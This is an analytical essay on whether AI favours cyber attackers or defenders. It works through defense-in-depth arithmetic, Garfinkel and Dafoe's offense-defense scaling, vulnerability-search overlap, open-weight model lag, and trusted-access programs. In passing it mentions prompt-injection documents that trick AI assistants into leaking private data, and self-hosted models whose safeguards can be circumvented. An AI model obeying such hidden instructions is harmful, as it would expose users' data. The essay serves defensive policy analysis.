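Many attacks are a chain of events, though the single-gap argument treats an attack as one event. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the Brighton bomber hid his device in room 629 of the hotel 24 days before it exploded. The bomb then had to stay hidden, go off at the right time, and be close enough to kill Thatcher, and only the last of these steps failed.

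Someone stealing data from a computer network usually has to get in, gain control of more accounts, find the valuable data and get it out. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Defense in depth means putting several barriers in an attacker's way.

But 3% is still high if there are many targets. An attacker who tries 100 of them has a 96% chance of at least one success. To keep the total risk at 1% across 1,000 targets, the defender would need 17 such steps at each target. Small improvements at each step also compound. If AI raised the attacker's success rate at each step from 50% to 80%, a five-step attack would succeed 33% of the time. In practice, the steps aren't fully independent, since one stolen administrator password may get an intruder past several barriers.

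Depth helps more when each step gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argues that intruders face their own dilemma, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of them to begin responding. If an intruder takes 100 actions inside a network, and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert is 63%. This is the same arithmetic as before with the roles reversed, and the more actions an intruder takes, the more likely the defender is to detect them.

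Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and the team often cannot control this because other departments own the computers. The alert must also come before the intruder finishes, and AI may shorten the time available.

An attacker's odds also depend on what happens after detection. Suppose the attacker with a 3% chance at each target also faces a 10% chance, after each failure, that someone stops him for good. His chance of ever succeeding is then about 24%, even with an unlimited number of targets. If the chance of being stopped is 50%, his chance of ever succeeding falls to about 6%. Police caught the Brighton bomber, and he went to prison, but a hacker in a country that won't arrest him may lose only a rented server and can move on to the next target.

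The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that defenders can't count on patching flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, so they should make attacks more complicated by building stronger barriers into their systems. The group bases this on a mathematical model that can help explain why barriers might matter more than speed. Companies can't use the model to work out how many barriers they need, because nobody can measure its variables directly.

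### Targets that matter more than others

If some targets matter more than others, the defender can protect those more heavily. Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 targets are critical, such as large power stations, and the defender has 100 times the attacker's budget. If the defender spreads its budget evenly, any target falls 91% of the time when attacked. If it instead puts 90% of its budget into the ten critical targets, they fall only 10% of the time when attacked, while the other 990 fall 99% of the time. The defender gives up little, because the ordinary targets would have fallen 91% of the time under an even spread.

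The attacker can respond by choosing an easier target. An attacker with a 10% chance of success against a power station and near-certain success against an ordinary target will still choose the power station if it is worth 100 times as much to them, but not if it is worth only five times as much. Robert Powell's 2007 work on terrorism belongs to a group of models of this choice. As Kovenock and Roberson explain, the attacker in these models can strike only one target.

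It can be hard to tell which targets are critical, though. Bejtlich points out that in most organizations, an intruder who controls one machine can soon control the rest. A receptionist's laptop may be worth as much to an attacker as the server that holds the company's secrets. Defenders can concentrate their money on the server only after they cut the easy routes to it from other machines.

### Defenders who spend more when attacks get easier

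The arithmetic so far also treats the defender's budget as fixed. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this is a common mistake in predictions about new weapons. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, but presidents didn't simply start dying more often, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and put the president behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy won't keep losing carriers. It will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the ships it would save, so more countermeasures are worth buying when the target is more valuable.

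The rifle example is an easy case because there is one president and a whole agency to protect him. Bulletproof glass for every mayor and judge would be harder to justify. A countermeasure that costs $1 million per site is well worth buying for an aircraft carrier, but a clinic that expects to lose $500,000 in a cyberattack would be better off accepting the risk. As attacks get cheaper, owners of small targets may tolerate more of them.

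Roberson and Kvasov's version of the Blotto game can be used to estimate the size of the adjustment, because each player in it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Imagine 1,000 sites, each worth $1 million to both sides, and an attacker with $5 million. According to their formulas, the defender should spend an average of $50 million, even if it has billions, and it will lose about 50 sites. Now suppose AI makes attacking four times cheaper, so that the attacker's $5 million buys as much as $20 million did before. If the defender kept spending $50 million, it would lose about 200 sites. Its best response is to spend $100 million, which reduces the loss to about 100 sites.

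In this example, Tabarrok is right that a simple projection overstates the damage, but the defender still loses twice as many sites as before and spends twice as much on protection. If AI also makes defending four times cheaper, as equal access might, the defender again loses 50 sites and spends $50 million.

Some critics object that Tabarrok assumes what he needs to prove, that an affordable countermeasure exists. Others accept that defenders adjust but doubt they will do so in time. If a new kind of attack arrives quickly and does irreversible harm, the victims may never get the chance to spend more on defense.

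*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* makes a similar point about another of Tabarrok's essays, which used the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from war as evidence that the balance is fairly stable. The reply is mainly about an AI that tries to take power from humanity, but much of it applies to human attackers too. An attacker who has the advantage for only a few years can use it to destroy or conquer a society, even if the balance later recovers. The average can also stay steady while the worst wars become deadlier. In the data Tabarrok used, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several wars in each century since have. This may be partly because later wars involved more of the world at once.

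According to the reply, attackers also may not help restore the balance. A state that invents a new weapon has to expect its rivals to copy it, so it has a reason to develop a defense as well. Attackers who don't share their victims' weaknesses, such as a gang that extorts money from hospitals, have no such reason.

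## The case that the answer depends on how much both sides spend

The other two positions could each be right at a different level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense can shift when both sides spend more, even if neither gains on the other. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border gives little protection because an invader can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may keep the invader out.

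France built the Maginot Line, a string of forts, along part of its eastern border but didn't extend it along the border with Belgium. Cost seems to have been a major reason, and the German invasion plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think France might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

### How the balance can change with spending

Their theory starts with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

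E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is some measure of success, such as the territory an army captures. One possible function for S is the lottery rule, A / (A + D). Doubling both investments leaves S unchanged under that rule but can change it a great deal under others.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance in two ways. "Ratio-for-success" fixes how much the attacker wants to achieve and divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would let the attacker achieve it. If $1 million is just enough to overcome a $3 million defense, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio means attacking is easier. "Success-from-a-ratio" fixes the ratio of the two investments and measures how well the attacker does. This measure suits the claim about equal access, because we can hold the defenders' advantage at, say, 100 to 1 and see what happens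 as AI makes both sides more productive.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. Suppose there are ten points, at most 10,000 troops from each side can usefully fight at each, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. If both armies have 10,000 troops, 8,000 attackers get through. With 20,000 or 30,000 on each side, 12,000 get through. With 40,000 the number falls to 8,000, and with 50,000 it falls to zero, because the defender has 5,000 troops at every point and the attacker can use only 10,000 against them.

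Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

1. Local defense superiority: if the defender fully covers a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
2. Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have a large enough lead at one or more points to gain from it.
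4. Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The fourth condition accounts for the argument that an attacker needs only one gap. The pattern still ends in the defender's favor, because under the first two conditions the defender eventually closes every gap. Some kinds of conflict don't meet all four conditions. Missile defense, for instance, probably fails the second because interceptors would get in each other's way.

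### The model of software flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

A(N − D) / N

as long as A and D are below N. If the program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker has about 90 zero-days. If each side finds 500, the attacker has 250. At 900 each the number is back to 90, and it reaches zero when both sides have found everything.

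Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as a defender, and that searching for flaws therefore does little to protect anyone. In the model, his argument holds only while the defender's search is sparse, in Chauvin's sense.

In this model, better search tools have the same effect as larger investments by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected that, other things being equal, automated searching would help attackers at first and defenders later.

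### Adding a resource advantage

Garfinkel and Dafoe chart the case in which both sides invest equally. Their formula can be extended to a richer defender, although the results below are not in their paper. If the defender finds R times as many flaws as the attacker, then A = D/R, and the expected number of zero-days becomes

D(N − D) / (NR).

This peaks at N/(4R), when the defender has found half of the flaws. The table gives the results for a program with 1,000 flaws. The last column shows the number of doublings during which the attacker can expect more than one zero-day, if AI keeps doubling both sides' effort.

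| Defender's advantage (R) | Attacker's peak number of zero-days | Flaws the defender has found while the attacker expects more than one | Doublings of effort this lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1 to 999 | 10 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 to 990 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 113 to 887 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | never | 0 |

An advantage of 100 to 1 cuts the peak by 99% and makes the dangerous period much shorter, but doesn't eliminate it. The attacker's expected number of zero-days falls below one permanently only after the defender has found about 887 flaws. Even then, the chance that the attacker has at least one is about 65%. To cut that chance to 5%, the defender would have to find about 995 flaws.

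The number of flaws matters as much as the defender's advantage in testing. To keep the attacker's expected number of zero-days from ever exceeding one, the advantage, R, must be at least a quarter of the number of flaws, N. In Anderson's story of the two software testers, Brian, the defender, can test 10,000 times as much as Paddy, the attacker, but the software has 1 million flaws. Paddy starts with about one zero-day. If AI made both men 50 times as productive, Brian would know half of the flaws and Paddy would have 25 zero-days, even though Brian's advantage hadn't changed.

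### Diminishing returns

The formula assumes that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is too generous. The researchers had AI agents search old versions of 20 open-source programs, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When they raised one model's reasoning effort, the share of these bugs it found roughly tripled, from 5.3% to 17.3%, but the cost rose about sixteenfold, from $8 to $131.

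If both sides search at random, they waste some effort finding the same flaws again. With 1,000 flaws and a 100-to-1 advantage for the defender, the attacker's expected number of zero-days then peaks at about 3.7. It falls below one for good only when the defender has found 97% of the flaws, and the dangerous period lasts about five doublings instead of three. Garfinkel and Dafoe also allowed for diminishing returns and found that the basic pattern still holds.

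### Overlap between the two searches

The formula also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides found flaws in the same order, a richer defender would always find each flaw first, and there would be no dangerous period. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people do, which would favor the defender.

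There is now some evidence that AI searches tend to overlap in the bugs they find. Paina and colleagues compared bugs of the same type and found that repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. Different models also tended to report similar types of bug. An attacker using AI may therefore find many flaws that a defender relying on people won't. If the defender uses AI as well, they should already have found more of the flaws the attacker finds.

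The models also tend to miss the same flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best four models each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one flaw, but all eight models missed 23.

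Attackers with similar models would probably miss those 23 flaws too, which is reassuring for defenders. It is less reassuring if the attackers have a better model, because the best four models still found about half of the flaws that few other models could find, while each of the others found at most one in five. Overlap therefore supports equal access only as a way to keep defenders from falling behind, and it doesn't protect them against an attacker who gets the next model first.

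Other tests found less overlap. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten relatively cheap models looked for flaws that AI systems had already discovered. The models could find most of these flaws again, but not in a single run. Dividing a fixed number of runs among several models uncovered more flaws than using them all on one model, because each missed some flaws that others found.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan five times on the same code. Of 158 familiar flaws, which a conventional scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 other findings, 80 appeared only once. Some of these may have been false alarms, and the researchers' employer, Snyk, sells the conventional scanner. But the result suggests that two people who each run the same model once could get quite different lists of unusual flaws.

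Low overlap between single runs is a much smaller problem for a rich defender. A rich defender can repeat the scan, like the online shop with its hundred searches, until little is left for a single run to find.

All four tests compared searches of the same code, and none involved real attackers. We can learn something from them about equal access, but not which flaws criminals would choose to look for.

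### New flaws and failed repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also holds the number of flaws fixed, but real programs keep changing, and AI-written code adds new flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports 17 kinds of vulnerability in code from three AI models. Nine kinds appeared in the code of all three, and no model's code was clearly more secure than the others'.

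Suppose 1,000 new flaws appear each year and the defender searches 100 times as hard as the attacker. If both search at random, the attacker will be first to find about one flaw in 101, or ten a year. If both sides double their effort, the attacker will still be first to about ten a year, but the defender will find those same flaws in half the time, so the attacker will have fewer zero-days at any one moment.

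The stock of old flaws may also be larger than it looks. Paina and colleagues estimate that the 2,457 fixes in their sample would grow to between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years, based on the rate at which maintainers were still fixing old bugs. These are mostly ordinary bugs, but a defender who judged the total from the first 18 months would have thought saturation was much closer than it was.

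The assumption that defenders fix everything they find is just as important. Suppose they fix only 90% of what they find, again with 1,000 flaws and an advantage of 100 to 1. By the time the defender has found every flaw, the attacker has found ten and can still use one of them. The defender then has nothing left to find, but the attacker can keep searching. If both sides multiply their effort by ten, the attacker will know 100 flaws and can use about ten. The balance therefore moves toward offense, then defense, then back toward offense. Patching rates vary widely in practice, so the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe depends on repair at least as much as on discovery.

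### Whether a defender can ever close every gap

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study when repeated testing and repair are enough for defense. They focus mainly on attacks on AI systems themselves, such as a document with hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into leaking private data, but most of the mathematics is general.

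Testing proceeds in rounds. In each round, every remaining gap has at least a chance e of being found. Every repair works, and no later update undoes it. If there are N possible attacks, the chance that any gap is left after t rounds is at most

N(1 − e)^t.

The chance that any attack remains unfound shrinks toward zero as the defender keeps searching, so the defender will eventually close every gap. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,146 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left. With 1 million possible attacks, 1,833 rounds are enough.

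The size of the attack surface has almost no effect here only because e stays the same. If a fixed testing budget has to cover a thousand times as many attacks, e might fall to a thousandth of what it was, and the defender would then need about 1.8 million rounds. Resources matter in this model because a larger budget can keep e from falling.

The result changes if the attack surface keeps growing, for example because an AI system gets new tools or can read longer documents. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can still close each gap eventually, but there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. For example, if a new attack becomes possible each week and the defender takes ten days to block it, every gap gets closed within ten days, but at least one is always open.

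Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each round tries one attack at random. Blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack just found, but about 29 if it blocks the whole family.

Sharing information across attack surfaces can similarly help defenders detect attacks. *The Adversarial Discount* considers a defender whose capacity to analyze warning signs is spread across N attack surfaces. The attacker's relative advantage grows in proportion to N if signs on one surface reveal nothing about the others, but does not depend on N if every sign is fully useful everywhere. Even a little sharing greatly reduces the effect of N. With 100 surfaces, if a sign is a tenth as useful on other surfaces as on its own, the number of surfaces multiplies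 the attacker's advantage by about nine instead of 100.

### When AI speeds up both sides

A defender may not need to close every gap if attacking stops being worthwhile. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan let the defender choose how fast to find gaps before an attack (m) and how fast to repair the damage after one (μ). The attacker then decides how hard to search. It gives up if

mμ ≥ vr/c,

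where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system, r is how productive its search is, and c is what the search costs. Suppose AI makes the attacker's search four times as productive. The defender can keep up by finding gaps four times as fast, or by doubling the speed of both discovery and repair. If AI makes both of them four times as fast, the defender comes out ahead. But if AI also lets the attacker steal data four times as fast once inside, v rises too, and the defender's gain disappears.

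An equal improvement in AI can help either side, depending on which steps it speeds up. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes a fourfold speed-up in which the average number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks rise from about 2.1 to 8.2 per unit of time. Attacks rise because each flaw is as dangerous as before and four times as many appear in a year.

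Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add the possibility that once one gang starts using a flaw, others copy it. The flaw stays open until the defender discovers it, works through a queue of earlier repairs, and patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of active attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's rate of discovery and its spare patching capacity, meaning the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws.

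In their example, the number of attackers initially grows at a rate of 0.15. The discovery rate (0.25) and spare patching capacity (0.20) both exceed that, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Then AI doubles how fast attackers arrive, how fast the defender discovers flaws and how fast it patches them. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, which is below the attackers' new growth rate of 0.55. Most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but a few stay hidden for so long that the average number of exploits becomes infinite.

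The result depends on Cosandal and colleagues' assumption that AI doesn't change the rate at which new flaws appear or the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on. If those rates doubled as well, the average would stay at 34. The average would also remain finite if attackers gradually lost interest in an old flaw, as they do in another version of the model. Equal speed-ups can therefore hurt the defender in this model, but the example doesn't show that they usually will.

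The same formula also shows how much a modest lead can help the defender. If AI doubles the attackers' rates but triples the defender's, the average falls from the original 34 exploits per flaw to about two. A defender with the same AI as the attackers might achieve this by using its larger budget to run more searches and repairs. Cosandal and colleagues find that a defender with a fixed total capacity does best when its discovery rate equals its spare patching capacity. A company that uses all its new compute to find flaws, without expanding its repair team, would not be following this strategy.

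### The objection that technology has no balance of its own

All these models start from a given attacker with given goals. An essay from The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the balance between offense and defense belongs to a particular conflict rather than to a technology, and that strategy and politics shape it at least as much as the technology does.

The essay describes a country that finds it hard to seize half of a mountainous neighbor. Seizing all of it is easier relative to what the neighbor must spend, because the neighbor has too few people to defend its whole territory. A defense that works against the smaller aim could then make the larger one more attractive. In another example, a country builds walls that no one can cross. A rival with biological weapons had held back for fear that an epidemic would spread to its own people. The walls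 remove that fear, so a purely defensive technology makes the worst attack more likely.

Garfinkel and Dafoe would accept much of this. They define the balance for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of actors, and their main result is that it can change even when all three are fixed. The objection is stronger against the general claim that AI favors defenders. A government might use the same model to protect its hospitals and to break into a rival's, so we can't simply count its compute as defense. If the government keeps the flaws it finds secret, some of what we would count as D in the formula belongs in A.

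Politics also affects how much defenders spend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is useful in practice only if companies invest in defense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance will depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for releasing AI systems. A country could have enough compute to reach saturation and still not reach it, because the organizations with the flaws don't have that compute.

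## How large the resource gap is and how long it lasts

In the model of software flaws, a defender who can search 1,000 times as hard as the attacker is much safer than one who can search only ten times as hard. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but figures for parts of it suggest that it varies enormously from one attacker to another.

### What each side can spend

The price of running a model is the easiest part of the resource gap to measure. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated corporate network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that size cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

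OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to protect its networks, enough for 3,000 of AISI's runs. That many tokens would cost about $255,000 at the price of Opus 4.6, or $3,570 at the price of V4-Pro. A criminal with a fairly modest budget could therefore afford as many tokens as NATO uses, but would have difficulty getting a model as good as NATO's.

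The table compares what several attackers and defenders could buy at $85 a run.

| Who | Amount | 100-million-token runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | $1,000 | 12 | Guess |
| Large ransomware gang | $5 million a year | 59,000 a year | Guess based on reported income |
| NATO | Up to 300 billion tokens a month | At most 36,000 a year | Reported use |
| Members of Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | 1.2 million | Announced maximum |
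| Defenders subsidized by OpenAI | $1 billion | 12 million | Announced total |

The figure for the gang is a guess that a group with LockBit's income would spend 5% of it on AI. US prosecutors said in 2024 that LockBit had extracted at least $500 million in ransoms since 2019, or about $100 million a year. The last row is a program for which OpenAI set aside $1 billion of subsidized access in September 2026, to be used within six months.

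On these numbers, OpenAI's program is a million times as large as the lone attacker's budget but only 200 times as large as the gang's. The program's members also have to share its resources and use them to protect all their systems, while the gang can choose one victim at a time.

Broader totals give a similar ratio. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world spent $193 billion on information security in 2024. That is about 240 times the roughly $814 million in ransomware payments counted that year by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. The payments are a rough measure of attackers' spending, because the count leaves out fraud income and ransoms Chainalysis couldn't trace, but includes money that gangs keep as profit. Defenders also have to spread their spending over millions of organizations, so even a 240-to-1 advantage is thin.

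The largest companies could spend far more on defense than they do now. Meta plans up to $145 billion in capital spending for 2026, almost 180 times the ransom payments Chainalysis counted. Most of that money will go to Meta's own products, so the figure is better evidence of what a company could spend on defense in an emergency than of what it normally spends.

States have far more resources than gangs. The US Defense Department requested about $14.5 billion for offensive and defensive cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2025, which is more than the entire government budgets of many small countries. Other states' hacking budgets are mostly secret. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services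 to the US government, so it benefits from concern about such attacks.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The gap in money may persist for years, but what money buys changes quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the performance of an AI model as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing power to train it, f_h converts the money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

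Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about 3.6-fold a year. The cost of training one image classifier fell at close to that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

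Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the largest investors reach new capabilities first. If costs fall threefold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. By then, a company that still spends $100 million will get a model that would cost $10 billion today. Someone with $10,000 will have to wait another 4.2 years for the original capability.

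Big investors have also increased their spending, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later.

A performance ceiling narrows the gap between the leaders' models and everyone else's. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer company can't gain much by training a better digit reader, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders near a ceiling could still defend themselves by running more or faster copies of their models. The claim about equal access describes this situation, because below the ceiling the leaders also have better models, which makes their access privileged.

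The 4.2-year delay for attackers is based on the initial assumption that people can use only AI models they train themselves. In practice, a company may spend $100 million training a model and then publish it, and an attacker who downloads it pays only to run it. The delay can therefore be a few months.

The cost of running models also falls. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, so an attacker who needs only these simpler skills can buy about 45 times as many attempts for the same money. These are advertised prices, which may differ from what the computing costs, and V4-Pro did worse than its rivals on AISI's longer simulated attacks.

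### How far attackers' models trail

Open-weight models are the best guide to what a criminal can use without supervision. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on multi-step attacks, although AISI had fewer tests of multi-step attacks.

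A later comparison doesn't show the gap closing further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines many hacking tests. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on it, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research organization where Barry works, found an average lag of only four months between January and May 2026 on a similar index of general ability, so closed models may have a longer lead in hacking than they usually do.

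A six-month lag matters more when models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six or seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. The best closed models have since improved even faster. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, solved a test that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

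The lag also depends on the task. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the best closed models turned a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full control of the program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models.

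Closed models may have a smaller lead at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws. Its lead at finding them is harder to establish. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also given defenders up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

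If money caused much of that increase, the increase is better evidence for the resource advantage than for privileged access. No published comparison gave old and new models equal budgets across all these organizations, so we can't say how much the money and the new models each contributed.

### What makes access unequal

A defender may have trouble using the best closed models. AI companies make these models refuse some requests for help with hacking, and a hospital testing its own network may send the same request as a gang attacking it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program therefore lets approved defenders do more. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should grow with trust and safeguards. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's broad release, it initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according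 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Approval helps only organizations that can use what they get. TechInformed points out that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't operate such models themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors, but those contractors, who already have access to many clients' networks, would then also have to guard a powerful hacking tool.

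Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody has to approve the user. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, during a break-in at the company, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

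Criminals who avoid closed models because the provider can monitor their use have to accept open-weight models that are about half a year behind. The safeguards on open-weight models are a much weaker obstacle than monitoring. CAISI warns that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

Some attackers can avoid the delay. A criminal who steals an approved defender's account gets access to the defender's model. A state can train its own model, and Pilz and colleagues warn that states may also steal a leading model's files. Six or seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for criminals who rely on downloadable models, but a poor one for states.

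### When being ahead protects

Suppose defenders' models always stay six months ahead of attackers' models. Whether that protects anyone depends on what the attack requires. Let a(t) be the ability of the attackers' models at time t, and K(t) the ability needed to break into a particular target. An attack becomes possible once

a(t) ≥ K(t).

If the defender keeps using better models to strengthen the target, K rises and can stay above a. The target then stays protected for as long as the defender's lead lasts. If nobody strengthens the target, K stays fixed and attackers will eventually reach it, however far ahead the best defenders are by then.

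A hypothetical clinic has a network that would take a skilled person 20 hours to break into, and attackers' models can do up to 8 hours' worth of such work. If that limit doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach 20 hours in about six months. Making the network four times harder to break into would give the clinic another 9.4 months. To stay ahead permanently, the clinic would have to double the difficulty every 4.7 months.

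Chrome is closer to the first case because Google keeps searching its code and can update it everywhere. A hospital device that no longer gets updates is closer to the second. So is a person who can be talked into giving away a password, since people don't become harder to fool each time a new model comes out. The lead matters again in detecting intruders, because the defender's AI can improve along with the intruder's.

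Cheap models appear to be passing fixed levels of difficulty. The security company Irregular has a set of simulated attacks that no publicly tested model could complete at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that tests software by attacking it, says that cheaper models are "crossing a certain threshold" and can now overtake better ones because users can afford to run them for longer. Six months earlier, he says, the cheaper models would have lost their way on complex tasks.

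If nobody is watching, an attacker can succeed with a model much less reliable than the best ones by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 captured CAISI and AISI's whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success. At GLM-5.2's price, those 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Defenders of a real network might detect the attacker on the first attempt, which the simulation doesn't allow for.

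Repetition would have helped much less with the Chrome flaws, since Kimi K3 didn't gain full control in any of the 41 cases. Defenders still had time to fix the Chrome flaws that only closed models could exploit.

In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that attackers "don’t need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm."

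### The "defender's window"

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period for building defenses. They argue that governments should require developers to share what they learn during this period, and that developers shouldn't shorten it by publishing their models.

OpenAI bases its cybersecurity policy on a similar idea, which its president, Greg Brockman, explained in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026. He writes that earlier that year OpenAI began releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies have since released open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. He wants defenders to find and repair old flaws before attackers can use such models to exploit them. As a small example, he reports that a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 problems with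 his own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments published in October, describes a brief window in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." It proposes that governments require AI developers, the companies that host models, and the organizations that use them to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in fixing decades-old problems such as insecure software and poor maintenance.

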